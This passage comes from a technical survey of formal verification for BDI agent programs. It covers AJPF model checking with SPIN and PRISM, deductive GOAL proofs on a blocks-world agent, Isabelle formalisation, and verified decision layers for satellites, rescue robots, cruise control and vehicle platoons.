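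AJPF normally runs the program again for every property it checks. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster modified it to run the program once and pass the resulting graph of states to a faster tool. The user lists in advance the facts to track, such as "agent 1 believes it has reached its destination". AJPF records whether each fact is true in each state and writes out the states and transitions in PROMELA. SPIN can then check properties of the graph without executing any Java.

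They tested this approach on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites, using six properties of increasing complexity. For the simplest property, AJPF took 5 minutes 25 seconds alone and 5 minutes 19 seconds with SPIN. For the fifth, the times were 9 minutes 22 seconds and 8 minutes 37 seconds. AJPF ran out of memory for nested calls while building the automaton for the sixth property, but SPIN checked it in 22 seconds after AJPF spent almost 9 minutes generating the graph.

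The gain on a single property is small. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, the later journal version by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, says it is unclear whether individual checks become faster. The saving comes from reusing the graph across properties. AJPF took almost 37 minutes to check the first five properties separately. Generating one graph with all the relevant facts took about 9 minutes, and checking all six properties in SPIN added less than a minute.

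Export also makes it possible to ask about probabilities. Dennis and colleagues added a way to label transitions with probabilities and sent the graph to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Their example was an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects 90 per cent of possible collisions. PRISM calculated a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft would take evasive action when it needed to, which is just the radar's detection rate. The chance fell to 30 per cent in a fuller model, where the aircraft could also receive instructions to land or change course.

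Using one graph to check several properties has two drawbacks. When AJPF checks a single "eventually" property, it can stop following a run as soon as the required event occurs, but a shared graph has to include everything that happens afterwards. AJPF also has to generate the graph again if a later property mentions a belief that was not on the original list.

### Other routes

In 2010, Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk published a similar method for GOAL, using the language's own interpreter to generate the states for a model checker. According to Dennis and colleagues, the three compared tools for GOAL and concluded that every approach built on an existing model checker was similarly slow. AJPF performed about as well as a comparable system written in Maude, a language for running formal definitions.

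More recent work has returned to translation. Yi Yang and Tom Holvoet designed vGOAL, a variant of GOAL, with verification in mind. Their 2024 work on model checking generates a finite model from a vGOAL program for an existing model checker. Like AgentSpeak(F), vGOAL restricts the language to make programs easier to check.

Blair Archibald, Muffy Calder and colleagues use bigraphs, a mathematical notation in which nodes can be both nested and linked. They represent an agent's beliefs, plans and intentions as a bigraph, and each rule of the BDI language as a way of rewriting part of it. A tool applies the rules repeatedly to generate all the reachable states. Their encoding covers CAN, a language that extends AgentSpeak with features such as recovery from failed plans, and they proved that it follows CAN's formal definition. They check how a program behaves under that definition, so the result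 doesn't cover the interpreter that eventually runs the program.

### Trusting the interpreter and the virtual machine

AJPF has the opposite weakness. It runs a real interpreter, but nobody has proved that the interpreter follows the language's definition. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this for GOAL and add that they implemented a variant of the published definition. They believe a proof of equivalence would be feasible but did not attempt one.

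How much this matters depends on which interpreter runs the finished system. If it is the one AJPF used, a fault that makes the interpreter choose the wrong plan will also occur during the search, where a suitable property can expose it. Many programmers prefer a language's standard interpreter, which is often faster and easier to use. Dennis and colleagues compare the decision to choosing between two C compilers. If the system runs on the standard interpreter, the verification result applies to it only as far as the two interpreters agree.

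Even with the same interpreter, AJPF could miss some faults. It decides whether B(ag, f) is true by calling the procedure that the agent uses to test the guards of its plans. If that procedure gave a wrong answer, the agent would act on it and AJPF would use the same wrong answer to evaluate the property.

Verification with JPF also assumes that the ordinary Java virtual machine running the finished program will execute it in the same way as JPF's virtual machine. JPF relies on programmers to mark the variables it should ignore when comparing states, such as counters that only collect statistics. If they marked a variable that affected the agent's behaviour, JPF could treat two different states as the same and skip part of the search.

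The component of AJPF that checks temporal properties is another weak point. Dennis and colleagues say its correctness is much less assured than that of SPIN, which has had decades of development, although they tested theirs against well-known pitfalls. Exporting the graph lets SPIN do this checking, but AJPF still has to generate the states correctly. A developer using the result as evidence for certification might then have to show that both tools are reliable, separately and perhaps in combination, which can be expensive.

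## A blocks-world agent: proving a program correct by deduction

Webster and colleagues had to run a new, longer check for each bidder they added to their auction. A single deductive proof can cover problems of every size because it works from the program's rules instead of visiting its states, but someone has to find the proof.

The blocks world is a standard test problem in planning research. Blocks of equal size stand in towers on a table with unlimited room. The task is to build a given set of towers by moving one block at a time from the top of a tower. Hindriks, Jonker and Pasman, in *Exploring Heuristic Action Selection in Agent Programming*, present an agent for this task written in GOAL. Their example has seven blocks:

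| | Towers, each listed from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| Start | a, b, c; d, e; f, g |
| Goal | a, e, b; f, d, c; g |

The agent's beliefs describe the current towers, and two rules select its moves. In simplified notation, they are:

`if B tower(Y,T) and G tower(X,Y,T), then move(X,Y)`
`if G tower(X,T), then move(X,table)`

`tower(X,Y,T)` means that X stands on Y, which stands on the remaining blocks T, down to the table. B marks something the agent believes, and G marks something it wants and does not yet believe. A block is in position if it has the right block (or the table) directly beneath it and every block below it is also in position. Otherwise it is misplaced. At the start only c and g are in position. The first rule moves a misplaced block into position, and the second moves any misplaced block to the table. Only a clear block, one with nothing on top of it, can move. When several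 moves are possible, the agent chooses arbitrarily.

### Hoare triples for an agent's actions

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, presents the proof method. Its journal version is *A verification framework for agent programming with declarative goals* (2007). The GOAL language treats a goal as a condition to make true, as logicians do, whereas earlier agent languages mostly treated it as a series of things to do. The same formulas can therefore appear in a GOAL program and in a proof about it.

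A GOAL agent's mental state consists of its beliefs and its goals. The beliefs must be consistent, each goal must be consistent in itself, and the agent cannot have a goal it believes it has already achieved. Two goals may conflict, since the agent might achieve them at different times. A program is a set of conditional actions, each pairing a condition on the mental state with an action the agent may take when the condition holds.

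A Hoare triple {φ} a {ψ} describes a single action. If φ holds before the agent attempts a, then ψ holds afterwards. If the agent attempts an action that is impossible at that moment, nothing changes, so ψ must hold already. The programmer supplies triples for the effects of each action on the agent's beliefs. Most effects on goals then follow from a general rule, which applies to every action except one that explicitly drops the goal:

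{Gφ} a {Bφ ∨ Gφ}

An agent that has the goal φ will, after any such action, either believe φ or still have it as a goal.

De Boer and colleagues proved that triples are enough to establish certain properties of whole runs:

| Property | Meaning | What to prove |
|---|---|---|
| φ unless ψ | Once φ holds, it goes on holding until ψ does, or forever | {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ} for every conditional action b |
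| φ ensures ψ | The same, and ψ does eventually hold | The triples above, and {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ} for at least one b |
| φ leads to ψ | If φ holds, ψ holds then or later | A combination of "ensures" steps |

One helpful action is enough for "ensures" because the framework assumes weak fairness, which means the agent never permanently ignores an action that remains possible. The number of runs grows exponentially with the size of the program, but a proof only requires examining the program's text. De Boer and colleagues' own example is an agent that buys two books online, and its proof is a chain of seven "ensures" steps.

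### A proof for the blocks

The same rules apply to the blocks-world agent. At the start, a stands on b and is clear, and the specification of `move` gives this triple:

{B on(a,b) ∧ B clear(a)} move(a,table) {B on(a,table) ∧ ¬B on(a,b)}

A proof also needs triples for what a move leaves alone, called frame axioms. One of them is {B on(d,e)} move(a,table) {B on(d,e)}.

An invariant is a property that holds throughout every run. Block c starts in position on the table, and "c is on the table" is an invariant if every conditional action preserves it. Actions that move other blocks leave c where it is. Actions that move c require c to be misplaced, so the agent does not carry them out while c is in position. By the same reasoning, the agent never moves any block that is in position.

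The proof that the agent finishes uses a score for each block: 0 if it is in position, 1 if it is misplaced on the table, and 2 if it is misplaced on another block. The total at the start is 9. A move changes only the score of the block that moves, because that block has nothing on top of it. The first rule reduces the block's score to 0. The second reduces a score of 2 to 1, or to 0 if the block belongs on the table.

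| Move | Total score afterwards |
|---|---|
| a to the table | 8 |
| b to the table | 6 |
| d onto c | 4 |
| f onto d | 2 |
| e onto b | 1 |
| a onto e | 0 |

The one exception is that the second rule also applies to a misplaced block already on the table. If the agent deletes the block's old location before adding the new one, moving it to the table changes nothing. An agent that moved d to the table could then choose to move it there again forever. Weak fairness excludes that run, provided that a useful move is always available.

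Such a move always exists while the total is above 0. If a misplaced block stands on another block, the top block of that tower is misplaced too, and the second rule can put it on the table. Otherwise, all the misplaced blocks are on the table, and the lowest block missing from an unfinished goal tower belongs on a block that is already in position. That destination block must be clear, because anything on top of it would be misplaced and would not be on the table. The first rule can therefore make the move.

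Each arrangement with a score k above 0 therefore ensures a score below k. Combining the arrangements and chaining the steps proves that the start leads to every block being in position. The argument works for any number of blocks, and n blocks need at most 2n useful moves. However, De Boer and colleagues' logic has no variables, so each number of blocks is a separate program within it. The general result comes from an ordinary mathematical argument about all those programs.

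The proof does not show that the agent is efficient. Six moves are the minimum here, but an agent that first puts every misplaced block on the table takes eight. Hindriks and colleagues note that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard in general.

### What the proof assumes

In this framework an action is an update of the agent's beliefs, so the triple for moving block a describes what the agent believes afterwards. If a gripper dropped the block on the floor, the agent would still believe it was on the table. De Boer and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their shopping example, where the agent ends up having bought the books "or believing to have bought" them. The proof also doesn't cover the path of the robot's arm, which requires methods that handle continuous motion.

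The framework also assumes that only the agent's own actions change its mental state. A person who knocked over a tower could raise the score, and a second robot with a different goal could keep undoing the first one's work. The proof relies on a fair interpreter as well, because one that always selected the empty move would never finish. De Boer and colleagues point out that a proved program stays correct under any weakly fair way of scheduling its actions, so an implementer can choose a scheduler for its speed.

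*A Verification Logic for GOAL Agents* (Hindriks, 2010) replaces the triples with a temporal logic that does have variables, and translates programs directly into axioms. The runs that satisfy the axioms are exactly the runs of the program, but only if the agent has at most one goal at a time. The obstacle to allowing more goals is describing when an agent drops one. An agent that comes to believe p should drop the goal p, unless p is part of a larger goal that it has not yet achieved. The blocks-world agent meets the restriction because its whole target arrangement counts as one goal.

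### Agents with plans

A GOAL agent in this framework completes one action before it chooses the next, and it stores no plans. In *A Logic of Agent Programs* (2007), Alechina, Dastani and colleagues developed a logic for SimpleAPL, a small language whose agents have beliefs, goals and plans. It is a form of propositional dynamic logic, in which formulas can contain programs. The formula [π]p means that p holds after every complete run of the program π, and ⟨π⟩p means that p holds after at least one. In *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, they translate an agent program into this logic so that a theorem prover can try to prove a property of the program automatically.

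An agent with two plans may finish one before starting the other, or alternate between them. A plan to move a and then b works by itself, but it may fail if a second plan puts f on b between the two moves. Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2010), in *Reasoning about agent deliberation*, therefore express each strategy for executing plans as a set of axioms and prove properties relative to that strategy. To handle agents that revise their plans while running, Alechina (2012), in *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs*, adds an operator for "having a plan".

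### Checking the framework in Isabelle

It is easy to make mistakes when writing a proof system on paper. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, one table gives the rule for conditional actions correctly, but the later formal definition swaps the precondition and postcondition in one of its premises. The swapped version would let someone "prove" that a conditional action has its effect even when its condition is false and the agent does nothing.

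A proof assistant guards against such slips. *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) rebuilds the GOAL framework in Isabelle/HOL, whose core program checks every inference. The framework takes about 2,400 lines. It includes machine-checked proofs that the rules for beliefs, goals and triples are sound, meaning they never lead to a false conclusion. It also includes a machine-checked proof that triples establish "unless" and "ensures" properties, which de Boer and colleagues had shown on paper.

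Jensen also requires the user to prove that the programmer's triples are compatible, meaning that some way of updating the agent's beliefs satisfies all of them. The triples serve as assumptions, and if they contradicted each other, any property would follow from them.

The example agent goes to a room, walks up to a block, picks it up, carries it back and puts it down. Only one of these five actions makes sense at any point, yet the example takes about 1,100 lines, or 220 per action. Jensen found that such proofs can become tedious because Isabelle's built-in automation does not suit them.

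The formalisation covers only single agents, and its logic has no variables. It also omits the step from GOAL source code to the logic. Jensen had outlined a mechanical translation in earlier work, but the example is Jensen's considerably simplified version of a real program. An error in the simplification could go unnoticed, as could an error in the hand-written PROMELA models of the Remote Agent.

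### Proof compared with exhaustive search

Seven blocks can form 37,633 arrangements, and ten can form about 59 million. AJPF needed a second or two per state in the auctions. At that rate, checking one goal from every starting arrangement would take 10 to 21 hours for seven blocks and two to four years for ten. The proof above covers both cases and any larger number of blocks.

However, the method does not supply the score, so someone had to invent it. If the table had room for only three towers, the proof would fail at the step where the agent puts a block on the table, and repairing it would require a new idea, whereas a model checker would only have to be run again. Model checkers exist for GOAL and for vGOAL, the subject of *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024). A failed proof attempt yields no counterexample, although the step where it gets stuck can be informative. Here, the empty table-to-table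 move was found because it was the only case in which the score did not fall.

Some recent tools combine elements of both approaches. *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) describes a tool that lets a user write rules about what actions cause, trigger or prevent, and then test a recorded sequence of states and actions against those rules. The check always terminates, but it covers only the sequence the user supplies. Part of the tool's language translates into Lean, another proof assistant.

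Isabelle can also generate executable code from its definitions. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) uses this feature for a method that trains systems to follow trajectories. An agent language could use code generation too, so that programmers define an agent in Isabelle and export it instead of simplifying existing code by hand.

### When AI writes the proofs

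AI systems can now do much of the work that Jensen found tedious. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), AI agents formalise correctness proofs for algorithms from programming-language theory. The agents work in Isabelle much as a person would, editing the proof files, searching for known facts, calling automatic provers and inspecting what remains to be proved. They start from paper proofs, some by human experts and some by AI. One aim of the experiments is to test whether formalisation can check the AI's own mathematics.

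Jensen's work similarly defines a language precisely and proves theorems about it. If an AI system wrote the 1,100 lines for the block-fetching agent, nobody would need to trust the system's reasoning, because Isabelle checks each step regardless of who wrote it. AI could also propose invariants and measures such as the block score. These tasks were the main reasons deduction needed so much expert labour.

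People still have to check that the theorem is the one they want. Isabelle users normally introduce new concepts through definitions instead of axioms, which makes it hard to introduce a contradiction, but a consistent definition can still be wrong. Suppose "in position" meant only that a block stood on the right block, and the theorem was that the agent never moves a block that is in position. Isabelle would accept a valid proof of this theorem, even though the agent could never repair a tower whose bottom block was in the wrong place.

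The proof also depends on assumptions about the environment. Isabelle can check that the agent reaches its goal if every move succeeds and nobody else touches the blocks. Tests on the gripper must establish whether it holds on to a block, and the interpreter's code determines whether the interpreter is fair.

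## Satellites and road vehicles: verifying a separate decision layer

The blocks-world proof covers an agent's decisions but not the gripper that carries them out. Many real machines also separate decisions from physical control, with the agent program above a conventional controller. Dennis and colleagues built a verification method around this division. They check the agent program by itself, then add any assumptions they need about the rest of the machine as explicit premises.

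### From a pressure reading to a belief

The satellite controller has four parts. The physical engine contains the feedback controllers that fire the thrusters. The continuous engine does numerical work on request, such as calculating a path to a new position. The reasoning engine is the agent program, written in a variant of Gwendolen. The abstraction engine carries all information between the reasoning engine and the other two.

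If a fuel line ruptures, the parts interact as follows.

1. The physical engine supplies a stream of pressure readings, each a number such as 65.3.
2. The abstraction engine detects the drop in pressure and adds `broken(x)` to a set of beliefs that it shares with the agent. Here x is the name of the thruster.
3. The agent selects a plan for a broken thruster and requests `change_line(x)`.
4. The abstraction engine turns this request into commands for the valves.

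This arrangement also makes the agent easier to check. Because programmers must write code for every belief the abstraction engine can create, a verifier can read the agent's possible inputs from that code. AJPF then needs no model of the controllers or of orbital motion. Whenever the agent acts, AJPF tries every combination of the shared beliefs the verifier listed. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues assume these beliefs change only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time.

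### From facts to beliefs

An engineer would like to prove □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. That requires a model of the world in which bad things could happen. Dennis and colleagues check instead that the agent never believes something bad is happening:

□ ¬B(ag, bad)

They write the formula as □B¬bad, which requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, whereas the version above also allows it to have no belief either way. AJPF's property language accepts only simple facts inside B, so it can express the version above directly. Requirements to achieve something change in the same way, from ◇good to ◇B(ag, good).

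A property about beliefs is much weaker than one about facts, as the example of the robot and the glass door showed. But the verifier has to consider only a finite set of beliefs, and the result does not depend on a model of radar, tyres or weather.

Assumptions about the agent's surroundings can recover some of what is lost through this change. Suppose AJPF has shown that the agent satisfies φ, and engineers have good reason to think that its surroundings satisfy ψ. If φ and ψ together imply ξ, then ξ holds for the machine in those surroundings, and ξ may be a statement about facts.

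### A search on nine squares

Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that searches a collapsed building for a buried person. They simplify the building to a 3 by 3 grid, and the robot detects the person only when both are in the same square. Its program repeatedly picks an unchecked square and moves the robot there. If the robot sees nobody, it marks the square as empty. The robot may leave once it believes it has found the person or has marked every square as empty.

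For the check, AJPF let the robot either see a person or see nobody each time it consulted its sensors. Two of the properties that held were:

□ (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

(□ ¬B human) → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

According to the second formula, if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in each of the nine squares. Neither formula mentions where the robot or the person really is. To reach a conclusion about that, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

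- **The sensors are correct.** At every moment, the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- **The motors are correct.** At every moment, the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- **The person does not move.** There is one square that the person always occupies.

It follows that the robot finds the person. If the robot never believed it saw anyone, then by the second formula it would eventually believe it was in the person's square. Correct motors would mean that it really was there, and correct sensors would mean that it then believed it saw the person, which is a contradiction. So the robot must at some point believe it sees a person, and correct sensors mean that they are then in the same square. An automatic theorem prover also found a proof for the 3 by 3 grid.

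The argument fails if the person can move. Suppose the person starts in the square below the top left corner. The robot checks the corner, marks it as empty and moves one square to the right, while the person steps up into the corner. The robot never returns to a marked square, so it checks the other squares, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Its sensors and motors worked perfectly, and both properties that AJPF checked still hold.

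A second robot can lift the rubble once the first has reported where the person is. AJPF could search all the combined behaviours of the two robots, but Dennis and colleagues also show how to check each robot separately, which avoids multiplying their states together. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component's result rests on an assumption about what the others supply. AJPF verified that if the searcher believes it has found the person, it eventually believes it has sent a message. It also verified that if the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes the person is free. Assuming every message arrives, these results combine into a guarantee about the pair.

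In another version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. AJPF cannot show that this robot will ever believe the person is free, because the rubble might never clear. It did show that the robot eventually intends to free the person, unless the robot already believes the person is free.

### Choices and outcomes

These proofs concern the agent's choices, which do not always determine whether the outcome is safe. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives an example in which a robot on a 5 by 5 grid can divert two people who may walk into a hole at the centre. Before each move, a separate component predicts the result of every available action and discards those that are worse for the people. AJPF could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a person. It did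 prove, for each person, that if the robot believes the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in.

In earlier trials of the same idea, small physical robots stood in for the people, and the rescuer saved at least one of the two in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. The AJPF result rules out one cause of failure, a robot that could have helped and chose not to, but it cannot predict such figures.

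Dennis and colleagues reply to the objection that nobody can prove with certainty what a machine will bring about in the real world. Any guarantee of outcomes depends on assumptions about the machine's surroundings. If those assumptions are part of a large model of the machine and its world, users may never see them, and even the modellers may overlook some. In the rescue example, the assumptions appear in the theorem itself. Dennis and colleagues also point out that an agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, so people want to know whether it would make the same decisions as the human, given the same information.

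This is a good defence of stating assumptions openly, but the assumptions can still be unrealistic. The rescue theorem assumes that the sensors are correct at every moment. No real sensor achieves that, and the theorem no longer applies after a single false reading. Dennis and colleagues suggest replacing such premises with probabilistic ones, such as "if the sensor data is correct 98 per cent of the time".

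### Satellites in formation

The rescue robots were written as illustrations, but the satellite software came from a separate engineering project whose programmers had not planned to verify it. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes and is visible from a given ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle many problems without help. Each satellite had thrusters on the x, y and z axes, with two fuel lines per thruster. The agent had to move its satellite to an assigned position in a formation and switch fuel lines if one ruptured.

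The team had already tested the software in simulation, where a program called a gremlin introduced faults at chosen moments. It had also run the software on model satellites in a laboratory, where people pushed them off course by hand. AJPF then produced these results, among others:

| Property | Faults allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
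| It eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken | Thrusters x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| It eventually believes it is holding its position, despite faults | Thruster x only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The lead agent eventually believes the satellites are in a line | None | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Whenever the lead agent believes they are in a square, it later believes they are in a line | None | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

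The first result assumes that the continuous engine supplies a path when the agent requests one, and that the satellite reaches its position when it follows that path. The second property is weak, because an agent that detected a broken thruster and did nothing about it would satisfy it. Even so, allowing faults in three thrusters multiplied the number of states by about 500.

The third property is stronger because it requires the satellite to recover. Proving it requires two more premises, that switching fuel lines always ends the fault and that no fault ever forces the agent to abandon the manoeuvre. When Dennis and colleagues tried to include the same premises for all three thrusters, the automaton for the property became too large to build in a reasonable time, so they could prove recovery only for faults in thruster x.

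The analysis exposed cases that simulation and laboratory tests had missed. For example, news of a broken thruster could arrive after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, or a thruster that the agent had just repaired could report a fault again. The programmers had overlooked situations in which information changes unusually fast, and they added plans for these cases.

The lead agent has no sensors and receives only messages. Dennis and colleagues took these messages from the code of the other agents, so the results for the formation do not cover corrupted messages or a hostile sender. One of the leader's published properties also has a formula weaker than its description. The description requires that the leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions, but the printed formula requires only that a satellite on the left is not also in *both* the middle and the right. A leader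 that assigned a satellite to the left and the middle would therefore satisfy the formula. Replacing "and" with "or" in the formula would correct this.

### Why hybrid automata struggle with complex decisions

The traditional alternative is to model decisions and motion together as a hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes, such as accelerating and braking. Equations describe how quantities such as speed and position change within each mode. Other conditions determine when the system must leave a mode and what values it carries into the next. A model checker for hybrid automata calculates the whole region of values the system can reach in one mode, then uses it to find the possible starting values in the next.

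Dennis and colleagues give several reasons why this scales badly as decisions become more complex. The region for a mode depends on the system's values when it enters that mode. If a car can start braking at either 20 or 30 metres per second, the checker may have to calculate the braking region twice. This makes it hard to check a few modes by themselves or to reuse results after a change.

Many tools also accept only linear hybrid automata, in which every condition is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. A modeller has to break a more complicated decision into a chain of extra modes, during which the car's equations of motion stay the same. Each of those modes may then split into several regions. The verification result applies to a model of the system, not to the program that will run on board.

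Modellers often avoid the problem by letting the automaton choose freely among all the decisions the program might make. This keeps the model small, but it can produce false alarms about decisions the real program would never make. An agent check models the decisions in full but leaves out the motion, so the two kinds of analysis can complement each other.

### Cruise control: joining decisions to motion

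KeYmaera is a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour. A user describes the system as a hybrid program, which combines ordinary instructions with differential equations, and a proof covers every speed and position that satisfies its assumptions. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists applications to motorway traffic, aircraft collision-avoidance manoeuvres and the European Train Control System. According to *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014), KeYmaera proves some systems safe automatically but needs substantial guidance from the user for others. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses its successor.

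Sarah Loos, André Platzer and Ligia Nistor used KeYmaera to prove that cars with one kind of adaptive cruise control do not collide. They began with two cars in one lane and extended the result to any number of cars and lanes. Under their rules, a following car may brake at any time, or stay still if it has stopped. It may choose any other acceleration, up to a maximum, only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front.

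The safe distance comes from a worst case. Suppose the follower, at speed v_f, accelerates at A for the whole reaction time ε and then brakes at b, the weakest braking it may use. It travels εv_f + Aε²/2 before it starts to brake and (v_f + Aε)²/2b afterwards. Meanwhile the leader, at speed v_l, brakes as hard as any car can, at B, and stops after v_l²/2B. If the cars start at positions x_f and x_l, the follower stops behind the leader when

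x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

For example, let both cars travel at 30 metres per second with a reaction time of half a second, and let A, b and B be 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The follower then needs a gap of just over 55 metres.

Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent that receives the result of this calculation as the belief `safe`. They gave it aims that the KeYmaera model does not include. It tries to reach the speed limit, it responds to the driver's pedals, and in a version with several lanes it keeps left except when overtaking, as the British Highway Code requires. AJPF then showed that these aims never lead it to accelerate when it does not believe that it is safe:

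□ (A(car, accelerate) → B(car, safe))

AJPF also proved the corresponding property for each direction of lane change.

KeYmaera shows that cars that follow the rules do not collide, and AJPF shows that the agent follows the rule about accelerating. Combining these results also requires that the belief `safe` be present only when the inequality holds, that the controller carry out the agent's commands, and that the agent reconsider its decision at least once every ε seconds. If a programmer left the term εv_f out of the calculation, the required gap in the example would shrink from 55 metres to 34, but AJPF would still report success because it does not check the distance.

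The rules also require a moving car to brake when it is not at a safe distance. The formula above does not cover this, since an agent that held its speed would satisfy it. The program contains a plan to brake when `safe` stops being true, so a second property could check that the agent always uses it.

Agent verification has also covered what a car should do when it cannot avoid a collision. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) presents a Gwendolen program for a taxi on a simulated grid, where each obstacle has a damage level of low, moderate or high. Verification with AJPF showed that the taxi always chooses a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and otherwise a moderate one if possible. These levels describe damage to the vehicle, so the taxi could satisfy the property and still hit a pedestrian instead of a wall.

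### A platoon: decisions and deadlines

Whether the agent reconsiders within ε seconds is a question about time, and AJPF has no clock. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, met this limitation in software for a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a professional driver. Each vehicle has a Gwendolen agent that negotiates with the leader by radio. To join in front of a vehicle X that is already in the platoon, a newcomer goes through these steps:

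1. It asks the leader for permission.
2. If the platoon is not full, the leader tells X to open a gap of about 17 metres. It sends its agreement once X has done so.
3. The newcomer's driver changes lane by hand.
4. The agent switches on automatic speed control, and the vehicle closes up on the one in front.
5. When the distance is below 20 metres, the agent switches on automatic steering and informs the leader.
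6. The leader tells X to reduce its gap to the usual 5 metres or so, and confirms that the newcomer has joined.

To leave, a vehicle requests authorisation from the leader and then drops back to the maximum spacing. It returns control of speed and steering to the driver only after reaching that spacing. The driver then changes lane, and the agent informs the leader that the vehicle has left.

AJPF checked the agent of a single following vehicle against every combination of the messages and perceptions it might receive. The properties that held included these:

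- If the agent never believes the leader has agreed, it never starts a lane change or switches on automatic speed control.
- If it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front, it never switches on automatic steering.
- If it asks to join, receives agreement and is not yet in the right lane, it eventually starts the lane change.

These checks took around 12 hours. The first two properties are special cases of the real requirements. An agent that changed lane a minute before receiving the leader's agreement would satisfy the first one, which only restricts agents that never receive agreement. Kamali and colleagues also give a stronger form, in which the agent does not change lane until it believes it has agreement.

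Kamali and colleagues checked timing with Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks. A transition can reset a clock, or happen only while the clock's value is in a certain range. They built a model by hand of a leader and three followers, reducing each agent to the messages and commands it exchanges. Uppaal took less than 3 seconds to check properties such as this one: when a newcomer receives agreement, the vehicle behind its intended place has already made room.

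Uppaal also confirmed that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving between 30 and 50. These figures do not quite match the step durations that Kamali and colleagues give, which are 20 ± 5 seconds for a lane change and 10 ± 5 for a change of spacing or the final approach. With those durations, joining by one lane change, one approach and two changes of spacing would take 30 to 70 seconds. The model may instead have used 20 to 30 seconds for a lane change and 10 to 20 for each other step, which would produce the published bounds.

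Kamali and colleagues prove that the two sets of results hold together for the complete platoon. To check the agent, they remove the deadlines from its surroundings, so that "a message arrives within three seconds" becomes "a message eventually arrives". This is an over-approximation, so AJPF's results still hold with the deadlines in place. To check the timing, they replace each agent program with an automaton that has the same inputs and outputs.

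The theorem assumes that the agent's own reasoning takes no significant time and that no requirement combines a deadline with a belief. For example, it would not cover a rule that the agent must believe within five seconds that a gap has opened. Kamali and colleagues wrote the Uppaal model by hand, so they also derived temporal formulas from it and checked them against the agent program. These checks give some evidence that the model and the program agree, but they do not prove that the two always do.

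The verified program leaves out what the platoon should do when radio messages are late. Kamali and colleagues had planned one procedure for recoverable delays and another for dissolving the platoon when it could not recover. AJPF failed to verify any property when the program included these procedures. The results therefore cover normal joining and leaving, but not communication trouble.

### Adding the road

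In the platoon study, the driver was responsible for changing lane safely. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) automates this step with a controller that tracks space on the road. Each vehicle has a reservation, which is the stretch of road it occupies plus the distance it needs to stop. Before changing lane, a vehicle makes a claim on a stretch of the next lane, much as a driver uses an indicator. It may turn the claim into a reservation only if the claim overlaps no other vehicle's claim or reservation. During the lane change, it holds reservations in both lanes.

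The new controller exchanges the same messages with the agent in the same order as before. The AJPF results therefore still applied, so nobody had to repeat the 12-hour checks. Checking the larger system in Uppaal confirmed that it cannot deadlock, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that both manoeuvres still finish within the earlier time limits.

Kamali and colleagues show that reservations never overlap by reusing a theorem that Linker had proved in Isabelle/HOL for a more general lane-change controller. The theorem assumes that all vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind, and that all follow the rule about claims when they change lane near the platoon. The platoon's own controllers follow this rule, but a human driver in the next lane may not.

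Results carry over this way only while the agent program stays the same. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose agents that revise their plans when hardware wears out, for example when a planetary rover's movements begin to fail. They assume an agent would need to be verified again after revising its plans, and hope to identify cases where this is unnecessary.

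### A safety agent for nuclear sites

Designers of robots for hazardous sites have kept the separate decision layer. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a design, not yet implemented, in which a BDI agent receives all of a robot's information and makes the main decisions. Neural networks do only narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in images. Another component uses the agent's stored beliefs and plans to explain its decisions. In their example, a rover patrols a nuclear waste store, and an inspector could ask why it cannot go to a certain point. The agent would try out the instruction without moving the rover and report that the point is too close to a storage drum.

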